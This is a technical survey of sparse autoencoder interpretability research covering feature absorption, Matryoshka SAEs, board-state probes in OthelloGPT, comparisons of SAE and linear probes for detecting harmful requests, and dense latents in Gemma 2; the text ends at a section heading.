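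Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 for a real model by training SAEs at many L0 values and calculating the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Blended latents contain some of the same features, which makes them more similar to one another. In the toy data, similarity was lowest at the true L0. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the method gave an estimate of about 200 to 250, which was also roughly the L0 at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers on more than 100 tasks. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

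The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the exact optimum. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The method also assumes that the model's features point in nearly unrelated directions. If related concepts have similar directions in the model, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the right one.

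Individual first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below 200. The best L0 also varied by letter. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, so their results do not directly conflict, but an L0 that works well for most concepts may work poorly for some.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known repair changes how an SAE is trained, while keeping the budget. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls. The first group has to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

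loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over the group sizes m,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the parent's latent is in the first group and the child's is in a later one. If the parent's latent is inactive when the child is present, the first group reconstructs neither direction on 5% of inputs, for an expected error of 0.10. If the parent's latent stays active, the first group reconstructs the parent but not the child on those inputs, and the expected error is 0.05.

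Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents in five nested levels on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and used the first-letter test to compare them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs.

| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues also found a latent for female words that stopped activating on "Lily" and "Sue" as the dictionary grew from 300 to 1,000 latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had specific latents for the names.

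This repair introduces hedging, because the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner levels less weight to make the two effects cancel. This worked almost perfectly in a toy model. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved classification with small sets of latents and kept absorption low. But no single set of weights can balance every feature, and both distortions remained.

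### Results from 2026

Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on SCR and TPP, two tests of whether latents isolate single concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both could fall as an SAE received more training, and concluded that researchers should not use either test. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs now depends more on that test and on synthetic data.

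Two studies using the same synthetic benchmark rank Matryoshka SAEs differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built activations from 16,384 known features, most of them arranged in hierarchies. Of five designs, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, though imperfectly and with poor reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked Matryoshka last of four. With a budget of 100, its average similarity to the true features was 0.38, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.83 for TopK. *SynthSAEBench* matches latents and features one to one, whereas the other study averages the highest similarities, and the budgets also differed. The ranking of the repairs evidently depends on choices of metric and budget.

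Another proposal is the Matching Pursuit SAE, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests on hierarchical features. It selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. In *SynthSAEBench*, these SAEs reconstructed activations well, but partly by fitting the noise from overlapping features without learning the features themselves.

### General features and combinations

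As with absorption, an SAE can reduce the number of active latents by combining features that have no hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of "red" and "triangle", which may become "red triangle". Suppose every input has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. Twenty latents can represent every input with two active at a time, while a hundred latents, one for each combination, need only one. A sparsity prior favours the hundred if the dictionary has room for them, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. A larger dictionary can therefore make the explanation match the model less closely.

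A strong penalty can have the opposite effect when several specific features are present together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, whose members share a "fruit" direction and each add a part of their own with length α. If k members are present and each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk. A single shared latent costs λ but leaves an error of kα². The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

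λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three members present and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. They call this absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

With only one member present, the threshold is infinite, so no penalty gives the general latent a lower loss. This applies to first letters, because a token can be "short" or "snake" but not both. For features like these, the prior favours specific latents and combinations, and general latents don't fire on the cases that the specific ones cover. Chanin and colleagues warn that this makes SAE latents risky for detecting behaviour such as deception. A "deception" latent could work on most examples a researcher checks and still be inactive on a common kind of deception that has its own latent.

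## Othello boards and harmful requests: what probes find and sparse features miss

When an SAE has no latent for a concept, researchers usually can't tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it. A linear probe trained with labels shows whether the information is in the activations. Researchers have used probes to check SAEs on a small model that plays the board game Othello and on language models given harmful requests.

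### The board inside OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated games to predict the next legal move. The model's input never includes the board, yet more than 99% of its predictions are legal.

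*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers found the board in OthelloGPT's activations. Li's team first trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and the linear ones were wrong more than 20% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", depending on whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards, and editing the activations along the probe directions changed the model's predicted moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that such probes also work on models trained on variants of the game.

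A linear probe can classify many squares correctly without accounting for flipped discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives linear probes only the record of where each disc was placed, and they reach 80% accuracy with "mine" and "yours" labels and 76% with black and white. The score of over 99% with "mine" and "yours" labels therefore shows that OthelloGPT computes which discs flip, whereas the black-and-white linear probes found little beyond the placements.

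The board is a hard case for a sparsity prior because all 64 squares always have a state. An SAE with one latent for each of the 192 states (64 squares, three states each) would have 64 latents active in every position. The average latent would be active in a third of positions, far above the 10% threshold for a dense latent. An SAE can reduce the number of active latents by merging squares into groups, just as it can merge "red" and "triangle" into one latent. Suppose each state has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and the three states of each square are equally common and independent of the other squares.

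| Each latent stands for | Latents needed | Active at once | Total activation | AUROC of one latent for one square's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 192 | 64 | 64 | 1.00 |
| A pair of squares | 288 | 32 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Four squares | 1,296 | 16 | 32 | 0.52 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct every board perfectly, so L0 and L1 again favour the combinations. AUROC is the chance that a latent is more active on a random position with the state than on a random position without it, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. As the groups grow, single latents become nearly useless for reading single squares, although the latents together still encode the whole board.

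### Nine of 180 states

In 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues trained their own version of OthelloGPT, then an SAE with 1,024 latents on its sixth layer, to test how many of the states single latents could identify. They counted a state as identified if a classifier for it had an AUROC above 0.9. Linear probes met this threshold for 180 of the 192 states and failed only on the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. Single SAE latents met it for nine states.

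All nine latents distinguished an empty square from an occupied one, which requires only checking whether anyone has played there. The best latent for disc colour had an AUROC of 0.86 on a corner square, where discs can never flip. The best on any other square was 0.83. The SAE's latents therefore missed the colour of discs that can flip, which takes the most work to compute.

The first SAE used the same directions for its encoder and decoder. Letting them differ and training on earlier layers raised the count to 33.

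A weak model is unlikely to be the main cause of this result, though some readers blamed the training. Huben's model predicted an illegal move 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT, and the SAE left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. But another group had reported very similar results from SAEs trained on the sixth layer of the original model, using several sizes and L1 penalties.

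Others objected that the network need not use squares as its units, especially in late layers, where its main task is to determine which moves are legal. Singh and colleagues' results give this some support. They fitted small decision trees to the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The trees described 913 of them well, using rules that combine the states of several squares, such as a diagonal pattern that makes one move legal. Lasso regression on the same board features described the neurons less well, since a weighted sum of those features cannot express a rule that requires several conditions at once. A latent for a pattern of squares may thus reflect something the model computes. But the model also uses the directions for individual squares, as the edits along the probe directions showed. Huben worried that a model could contain a description that people understand, and that an SAE could find many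 readable latents without finding that description.

A third objection was that combinations of latents might carry the state of each square. One of Huben's latents, much like the grouped latents in the table, was active when squares F2 to F6 were all white. The SAE had about 122 active latents per position, more than enough for one per square, so a tight limit on the number of active latents cannot explain the missing squares. The L1 penalty could explain them, because total activation falls as the groups grow.

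### Rebuilding the board from many latents

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested the third objection. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and as many on a similar chess model, and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes the single latent that best predicts each state, measures its F1 score, and averages these scores over all the states.
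- Board reconstruction labels each latent with every state that is present at least 95% of the times the latent is active. It then rebuilds new boards by assigning a state to a square whenever any latent with that label is active, and measures the F1 score of the result.

The second rule allows a latent to miss most cases of a state, provided it is rarely wrong when active. A latent for a pair of squares would be active on only a third of the positions where one of those squares has a given state, giving it an F1 score of 0.5. Three such latents together would cover all of those positions and score 1.

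| Best score | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Most of the board state was therefore spread across many latents. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised OthelloGPT scored only 0.08 on board reconstruction, so the labelling rule cannot produce this result from just any large dictionary. But the rule requires knowing the board states in advance. A researcher without those labels would see thousands of latents for partial patterns, with nothing to indicate which ones together track a given square.

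The gap in coverage may be smaller than it looks. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026) reused the scoring method and noticed that it ignores empty squares, leaving 128 states, but still divides the total by 192. This means no SAE can score above 0.667. If the SAEs' published 0.52 was computed this way, the corrected figure is 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above this ceiling, so it must have been computed differently.

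Cao and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 latents and between 184 and 260 active at once. Their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because some of the SAEs were trained on rescaled activations, but similarly sparse SAEs can evidently differ in how much of the board their latents contain.

### Other tests on Othello

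Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, reach a conclusion more favourable to SAEs. They argue that SAEs reveal distinct features at each layer, such as corners and edges in the first and changing central squares later, whereas probes mainly find whatever helps classification. However, they used a looser threshold, an AUROC of 0.7, and compared maps that measured different things. The SAE maps show which squares the latents could classify, while the probe maps show how closely individual neurons aligned with the probes. The clearer pattern in the SAE maps is therefore weak evidence that SAEs describe the model better. They also looked for latents that track discs that can no longer be flipped, but the candidates varied between training runs, and they acknowledge that these latents may respond to simpler patterns at edges and corners.

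Sparse dictionaries can preserve a model's play even when their latents don't match simple rules about the board. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, studies a model that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board. It uses SAEs and transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input and can replace the layer. With either in place, 99.3–99.6% of the model's predictions were still legal. In the first layer, decision trees built from hand-written board features described 35.8% of SAE latents and 58.1% of transcoder latents almost perfectly. By the last layer, these shares fell to 6.8% and 1.8%. The thesis attributes most of the unexplained cases to missing board features, since more flexible classifiers with the same features helped little. Some of the latents may therefore represent rules that nobody had thought to write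 down.

An SAE can also be useful without having a latent for each square. Cao and colleagues looked for illegal moves without using labels by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next, taking an unusually small shift as a sign of an illegal move. This measure had an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 on the latents of a gated SAE, the best of the eight SAE types. Several other types also beat the raw activations. A probe trained on labels reached 0.94. Latents can make a signal easier to find when labels are missing, though Cao and colleagues needed labelled moves to learn which type of SAE worked best.

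### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of everything a language model represents, so researchers compare SAEs and probes on particular concepts. In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful user requests. They compared linear probes on the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B with probes that could use only a few SAE latents.

The researchers expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that can use every dimension may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents might have to rely on harmfulness itself. To test this, they trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are texts that try to persuade a model not to refuse, but the test set used different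 ones. Both also included harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting its words in the training set or finding synonyms for its words in the test set.

The result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Single latents could not separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents separated them almost perfectly and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The linear probe was nearly perfect on all three sets. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

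Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Such a probe isn't limited to a few latents.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when it uses the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when it uses the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

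Comparing probes on the activations with probes on the SAE's reconstruction helps separate information that the SAE spreads over many latents from information that it loses. On familiar prompts, the reconstruction kept almost everything the probe needed, but no single latent was enough, so the information was spread over several latents. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000, compared with about one in 20 for the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction. Some of the information that would have generalized to new kinds of prompts was therefore missing from the reconstruction, or at least harder for a linear probe to learn from it.

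These results do not show how much of the loss comes from sparsity, because a dictionary can also lack a direction if it is too small or was trained on the wrong data. Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE, and that the latents may represent accidental differences between the datasets just as well as they represent the concept.

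The SAE latents helped the researchers find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training sets. One of the latents that best separated the sets responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. Even so, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' failures to beat simple methods with SAEs.

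### A hundred and thirteen tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is a linear probe.

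They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the other five methods would help someone who always picks the method that does best on validation data. With plenty of training data, this person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average. Adding SAE probes also did not help when training data was scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison, SAE probes did not beat logistic regression when many labels were wrong.

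The SAE probes improved when sparsity was loosened, either by using 128 latents instead of 16 or by using SAEs with a higher L0. Dictionary width mattered little. The improvement is more direct evidence that sparsity contributes to the gap, although a higher L0 also improves reconstruction.

On eight tasks with altered test data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to recognise sentences that mention a living room. A latent for that phrase had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences, because it was inactive on the French phrase. This failure is similar to those caused by absorption, but the experiment doesn't show whether another latent covers the French phrase.

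The strongest result in favour of a single latent came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, one latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, which did better than logistic regression. A classifier with a single latent has little capacity to learn mistakes in its training labels. On the full dataset, however, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

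Another apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank in comparison with stronger methods. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than only its activation on the last token, they beat the standard methods on 19.6% of the tasks instead of 2.2%. When the standard methods included a probe that also combines information across tokens, this fell to 8.7%.

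### Would an ideal SAE do better?

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary by Kantamneni and Engels, argued that even with an ideal SAE, a sparse probe could do worse than a linear probe on the activations, because some concepts may combine more features than the sparse probe can use. Suppose an SAE has a correct latent for every feature, and a concept is the sum of 100 independent latents with equal variance. A probe that uses 20 of them captures 20% of the concept's variance, for a correlation of about 0.45, while a linear probe on the activations can reach a correlation of 1.

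This does not fully explain the results on harmful requests. About 20 latents were enough for familiar prompts, so the signal there wasn't spread across too many latents for a small probe to use. But the chosen latents, or the weights the probe gave them, did not carry over to other prompts. The loss from the reconstruction also remained when the probe could use every latent.

Sam Marks, a co-author of the board-game study, raised a related objection. He doubted that a perfect decomposition would generalise much better than an ordinary probe, so in his view the experiments test whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few concepts more than they test SAEs. Nanda, a co-author of both the Google DeepMind report and the study of 113 tasks, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts. Nanda's point is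 fair if the goal is to detect harmful requests. The experiments are a weaker test of whether the latents match the model's own concepts, because people chose the labels.

Marks thought it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of people to rank eight latents by relevance to the task, based on descriptions of each latent. Keeping only the top one raised the AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a text answers a question. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by altering the data. For living rooms, the most relevant latent was the one that did not respond to French.

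## Dense latents in Gemma 2: from suspected defect to working part

Despite their sparsity prior, SAEs keep producing dense latents, active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These latents often activate on text with no obvious theme. They could be a defect of training, or they could represent something the language model tracks on almost every token, which a sparsity prior fits badly.

### Opposing pairs in GPT-2 small

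In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) examined the densest latents in SAEs they had trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens, and increasingly so later in the text. The other was active on about 35%, mostly earlier. The next was strongest on the first token. Another, active on about 20% of tokens, responded most to repetitive text such as series of dates. Latents that recur like this probably reflect something in GPT-2.

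The ten densest latents also often included pairs that pointed in almost opposite directions, and the less frequent latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure", with one latent cancelling false activations of the other.

They also found that an SAE's settings can produce dense latents. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and SAEs with a budget of 512 active latents had many dense latents and were noticeably less interpretable. With a budget that large, an SAE can do about as well by learning the directions that explain the most variance as by learning sparse ones.

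### A penalty on frequent latents

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith of Google DeepMind tried to eliminate dense latents by changing the training penalty for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent outputs zero below a learned threshold. The usual L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so one latent that is active on 50% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as ten latents that are each active on 5%. Their penalty also depends on how the activity is spread over the latents. If a penalty squared each latent's frequency, for example, the single latent would add 0.25 and the ten together would add 0.025.

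Smith and colleagues argued that dense latents are worrying because researchers often judge an SAE by the average interpretability of randomly chosen latents, which hardly changes if a few very frequent latents are unreadable. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that one Gemma 2 SAE has a little over 100 dense latents among 16,384. These are less than 1% of the dictionary, but at least ten of them are active on an average token.

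In the discussion of the new penalty, a reader objected that frequent latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model. The researchers replied that this was quite plausible. They had released the penalty as a proof of concept and did not claim it was better than standard training.

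### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They then removed from the activations the subspace that the SAE's dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, though it would have had them if training produced them whatever the data.

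When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents, the retrained SAE still had its dense latents. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment is strong evidence that something in the activations causes the density, but it does not show that each dense latent matches a dense feature of the model. A dense latent could be a blend of many sparse features that share a subspace, and removing the subspace would also remove those features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such blends, but have no test to distinguish them from latents that match dense features.

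*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that SAEs with different random starts find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. We would expect this from a sparsity prior. When two signals are both present on nearly every token, rotating the axes between them hardly changes the number of zeros, so the prior does little to favor the model's own axes. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about latents whose activity follows both sentence and paragraph boundaries.

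### Why one signal needs two latents

Suppose the model stores a signal along one direction, and the signal's values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 across tokens. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a latent that points along this direction can represent only the positive values. A second latent pointing the opposite way can represent the negative ones. Each is active on half the tokens, and the two are never active together.

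An SAE could also use a single latent with activation s + 1 and subtract 1 in the decoder. Both solutions have one active latent per token, so their L0 penalties are equal. The total activation averages 0.5 for the pair and 1 for the single latent, so the L1 penalty is lower for the pair. If the SAE leaves values between −0.4 and 0.4 unencoded so that other latents can be active instead, each latent in the pair is active on 30% of tokens.

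To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

max over j ≠ i of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j).

The score is close to 1 when another latent points in nearly the opposite direction in both the encoder and the decoder, because the product of two values near −1 is near 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked for duplicates and found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

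A signed signal explains these results better than Gao and colleagues' conjecture does. One latent can cancel another's false activations only if both are active on the same token, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most opposing latents are never active together. The split into two latents still comes from the SAE, because the model can store both positive and negative values along one direction.

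### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues next looked at what dense latents represent, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found six classes and set a cutoff for each.

| Class | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text |
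| Context binding | Steering along the latent's direction changes the topic as expected in more than 75% of the cases where the topic changes |
| Entropy | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the output |
| Initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Part of speech | AUROC above 0.75 when predicting the latent's activity from whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
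| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most |

Only the context-binding and entropy classes were tested by changing the model's activations. The evidence for the other four comes from correlations or from the weights of the SAE and the model.

Latents that track sentences and paragraphs appear mainly before layer 10, while some that track position in the whole text appear at every depth. Adding extra line breaks did not affect the paragraph latents, so they seem to track real paragraphs rather than just formatting. The two densest latents in GPT-2 small would also fit this class.

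In the layer 25 SAE, 21 of the dense latents, or a fifth, are specific to an initial letter. One of them, active on 16% of tokens, affects tokens that start with R. These latents concern the next token, whereas the first-letter latents that Chanin and colleagues studied respond to the current one. The same SAE has narrower, sparse latents for beginnings such as "br", active on 0.6% of tokens.

Part-of-speech latents are most common in the first few layers, where many have an AUROC of about 0.8. In the principal-component class, an opposing pair of latents reconstructs most of the main direction of variation. Its meaning is unclear, but changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size did not remove it.

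#### Latents whose topic depends on the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active through long stretches of text, but the topic of those stretches varies between texts. For example, a pair of latents in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text three times: once normally, once with its activations pushed towards one latent of a pair, and once with them pushed towards the other. A second language model judged which latent's earlier passages each continuation resembled. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in topic went in the expected direction, whereas about half would have done so if the pushes had no consistent effect.

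The effect was specific to the text. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when it compared continuations with passages from the same text, and in 53–80% when the passages came from other texts that had activated the same latents.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers that mark which of a text's current topics is active. They cannot rule out that the directions have a fixed but very abstract meaning that nobody has recognised. If they do work like registers, no fixed label can describe these latents, which is a problem for the usual practice of giving every latent one meaning.

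#### Latents that adjust confidence

A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that gives every token a score. Some directions in the residual stream barely affect these scores. At layer 25, only 0.4% of the SAE's latents have more than a fifth of their encoder direction in the ten directions with the least effect. But three-quarters of those latents are dense, and they make up 40% of the SAE's dense latents.

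Such directions can still affect how confident the model is. Before computing the scores, Gemma divides the residual stream by its overall size, a step called RMSNorm. A large component in an ignored direction increases that size and so shrinks every score. If two tokens' scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring token gets 95% of their combined probability. If an ignored component then doubles the size of the residual stream, the gap falls to 1.5 and the share to 82%.

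Sun and colleagues ablated each of these latents by removing the information along its direction, then measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly. Some had much larger effects on entropy than 50 randomly chosen latents, and ablating one opposing pair lowered it. The study's best causal evidence comes from repeating that pair's ablation with the RMSNorm divisor fixed at its original value, which blocked the proposed route and substantially reduced the effect.

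#### The share left unexplained

Sun and colleagues say they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents. The entropy and letter tests cover up to 60% of the dense latents at layer 25, but some that passed the entropy test had almost no effect on entropy when ablated. These may carry another signal, such as one that directs where attention heads attend when they have no information to move. The classification also comes from one model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer.

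### A dense channel beside the SAE

If part of an activation is dense, an SAE could represent it separately and apply the sparsity prior only to the rest. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added a small linear channel beside the SAE and let the two reconstruct the activation together:

x̂ = BAx + SAE output.

Here A reduces the activation x to 24 numbers, and B turns them back into a vector of the original length. All 24 numbers can be active on every token without using the SAE's budget. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%.

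The SAEs with the channel also did better on two benchmarks at the same sparsity. One measures how well a few latents can classify text, and the other is TPP, which Chanin later advised researchers not to use. Some of the gain could come from the extra 24 numbers.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* checks that possibility using a channel with a single direction. In it, Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the remaining directions in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. When they removed one latent from the budget to compensate for the channel, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B kept 68–80% of the improvement.

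The gain probably comes from freeing latents that the SAE would otherwise use for the main direction. On tokens with extremely large activations, ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions that partly overlapped with it.

Deng and colleagues found that their channel had absorbed the top principal components and a few dimensions with unusually large values. They call this part of the activation a "computational scaffold". They tested its importance by removing it and measuring next-token loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct token.

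| What the researchers removed | Next-token loss compared with the intact model |
|---|---|
| The part that the channel had absorbed | 7.5 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the scaffold | 2.9 times |

Ablating the 787 latents did much less damage than removing the scaffold itself, so other SAE latents must carry a good deal of the same signal. This is possible because the scaffold has only 24 dimensions, while the dictionary has thousands of latents. A latent for an ordinary word or topic can point mostly outside the scaffold and still have a small component inside it. After the ablation, the small components of the remaining latents can add up to much of the signal.

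Deng and colleagues describe the scaffold as redundantly encoded by the dictionary. The loss figures would also fit a distributed encoding, in which the 787 latents and the remaining latents each supply part of the scaffold. Their test with MMLU exam questions comes closer to showing redundancy in the strict sense. Ablating 2,048 latents aligned with the questions' topics left topic classification virtually unchanged, so the remaining latents were enough. Removing the scaffold itself reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance.

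In the circuit searches on OR gates, a sparsity prior kept one of the model's several copies of a signal, whereas here the SAE spreads one compact component of the model over many latents. A researcher who ablates latents one by one, or even hundreds at a time, would therefore underestimate how much the model depends on that component.

### Whether damage proves use

If removing a part causes a large rise in loss, the model cannot handle the change, but it was not necessarily using the information in that part.

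Delisle and Tan show how the two can differ when an SAE reconstructs one direction from oblique latents whose components in other directions cancel. If two latents at 45 degrees on either side reconstruct the activation (1, 0), ablating one of them leaves (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5). This halves the real signal and adds a false signal as large as the half that remains.

To see which change raises the model's loss, they took the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects and removed only the part of each that lay outside the main direction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88–100% of the average loss increase from removing the whole latent. Removing the whole latent had therefore raised the loss mainly by breaking a cancellation inside the SAE's reconstruction.

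The replacement value also affects which latents look important. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each latent's activations with random values from that latent's distribution. When they did this on every token, only 4% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another training run. When they replaced only activations above zero, 83% of the top 50 did.

These problems are milder in Gemma 2 2B. The main direction accounts for 78% of the variance, compared with 97% in GPT-2. Even when the researchers replaced activations with zero, 87% of the most important latents had a match in another run. Deng and colleagues also removed the scaffold directly, so broken cancellation between latents cannot explain the 7.5-fold rise.

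That rise is still hard to interpret because it is probably too large to come from missing information alone. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a loss of about 12.5. A 7.5-fold rise would push the loss past 12.5 if the intact model's loss is above 1.7, which is normal for a model of this size on ordinary text. The damaged model would then be giving high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that removing the scaffold gave later layers activations unlike any in training. Removing a large constant could have the same effect, even though a constant carries no information about the text.

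Deng and colleagues describe the top 24 principal components as geometrically almost identical to the scaffold, yet removing the components did far less damage than removing the scaffold. Either the small difference between the two contains something vital, or the damage depends heavily on how the researchers removed each one.

The topic test is better evidence that the scaffold carries information, if a separate classifier reads the topics from the activations. If the damaged model must produce the answers itself, a drop to chance accuracy adds little evidence, because such a model would fail at almost any task. Sun and colleagues' RMSNorm experiment avoids this problem for the entropy latents because it tests a specific route through which they should act.

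### Structure in the reconstruction error

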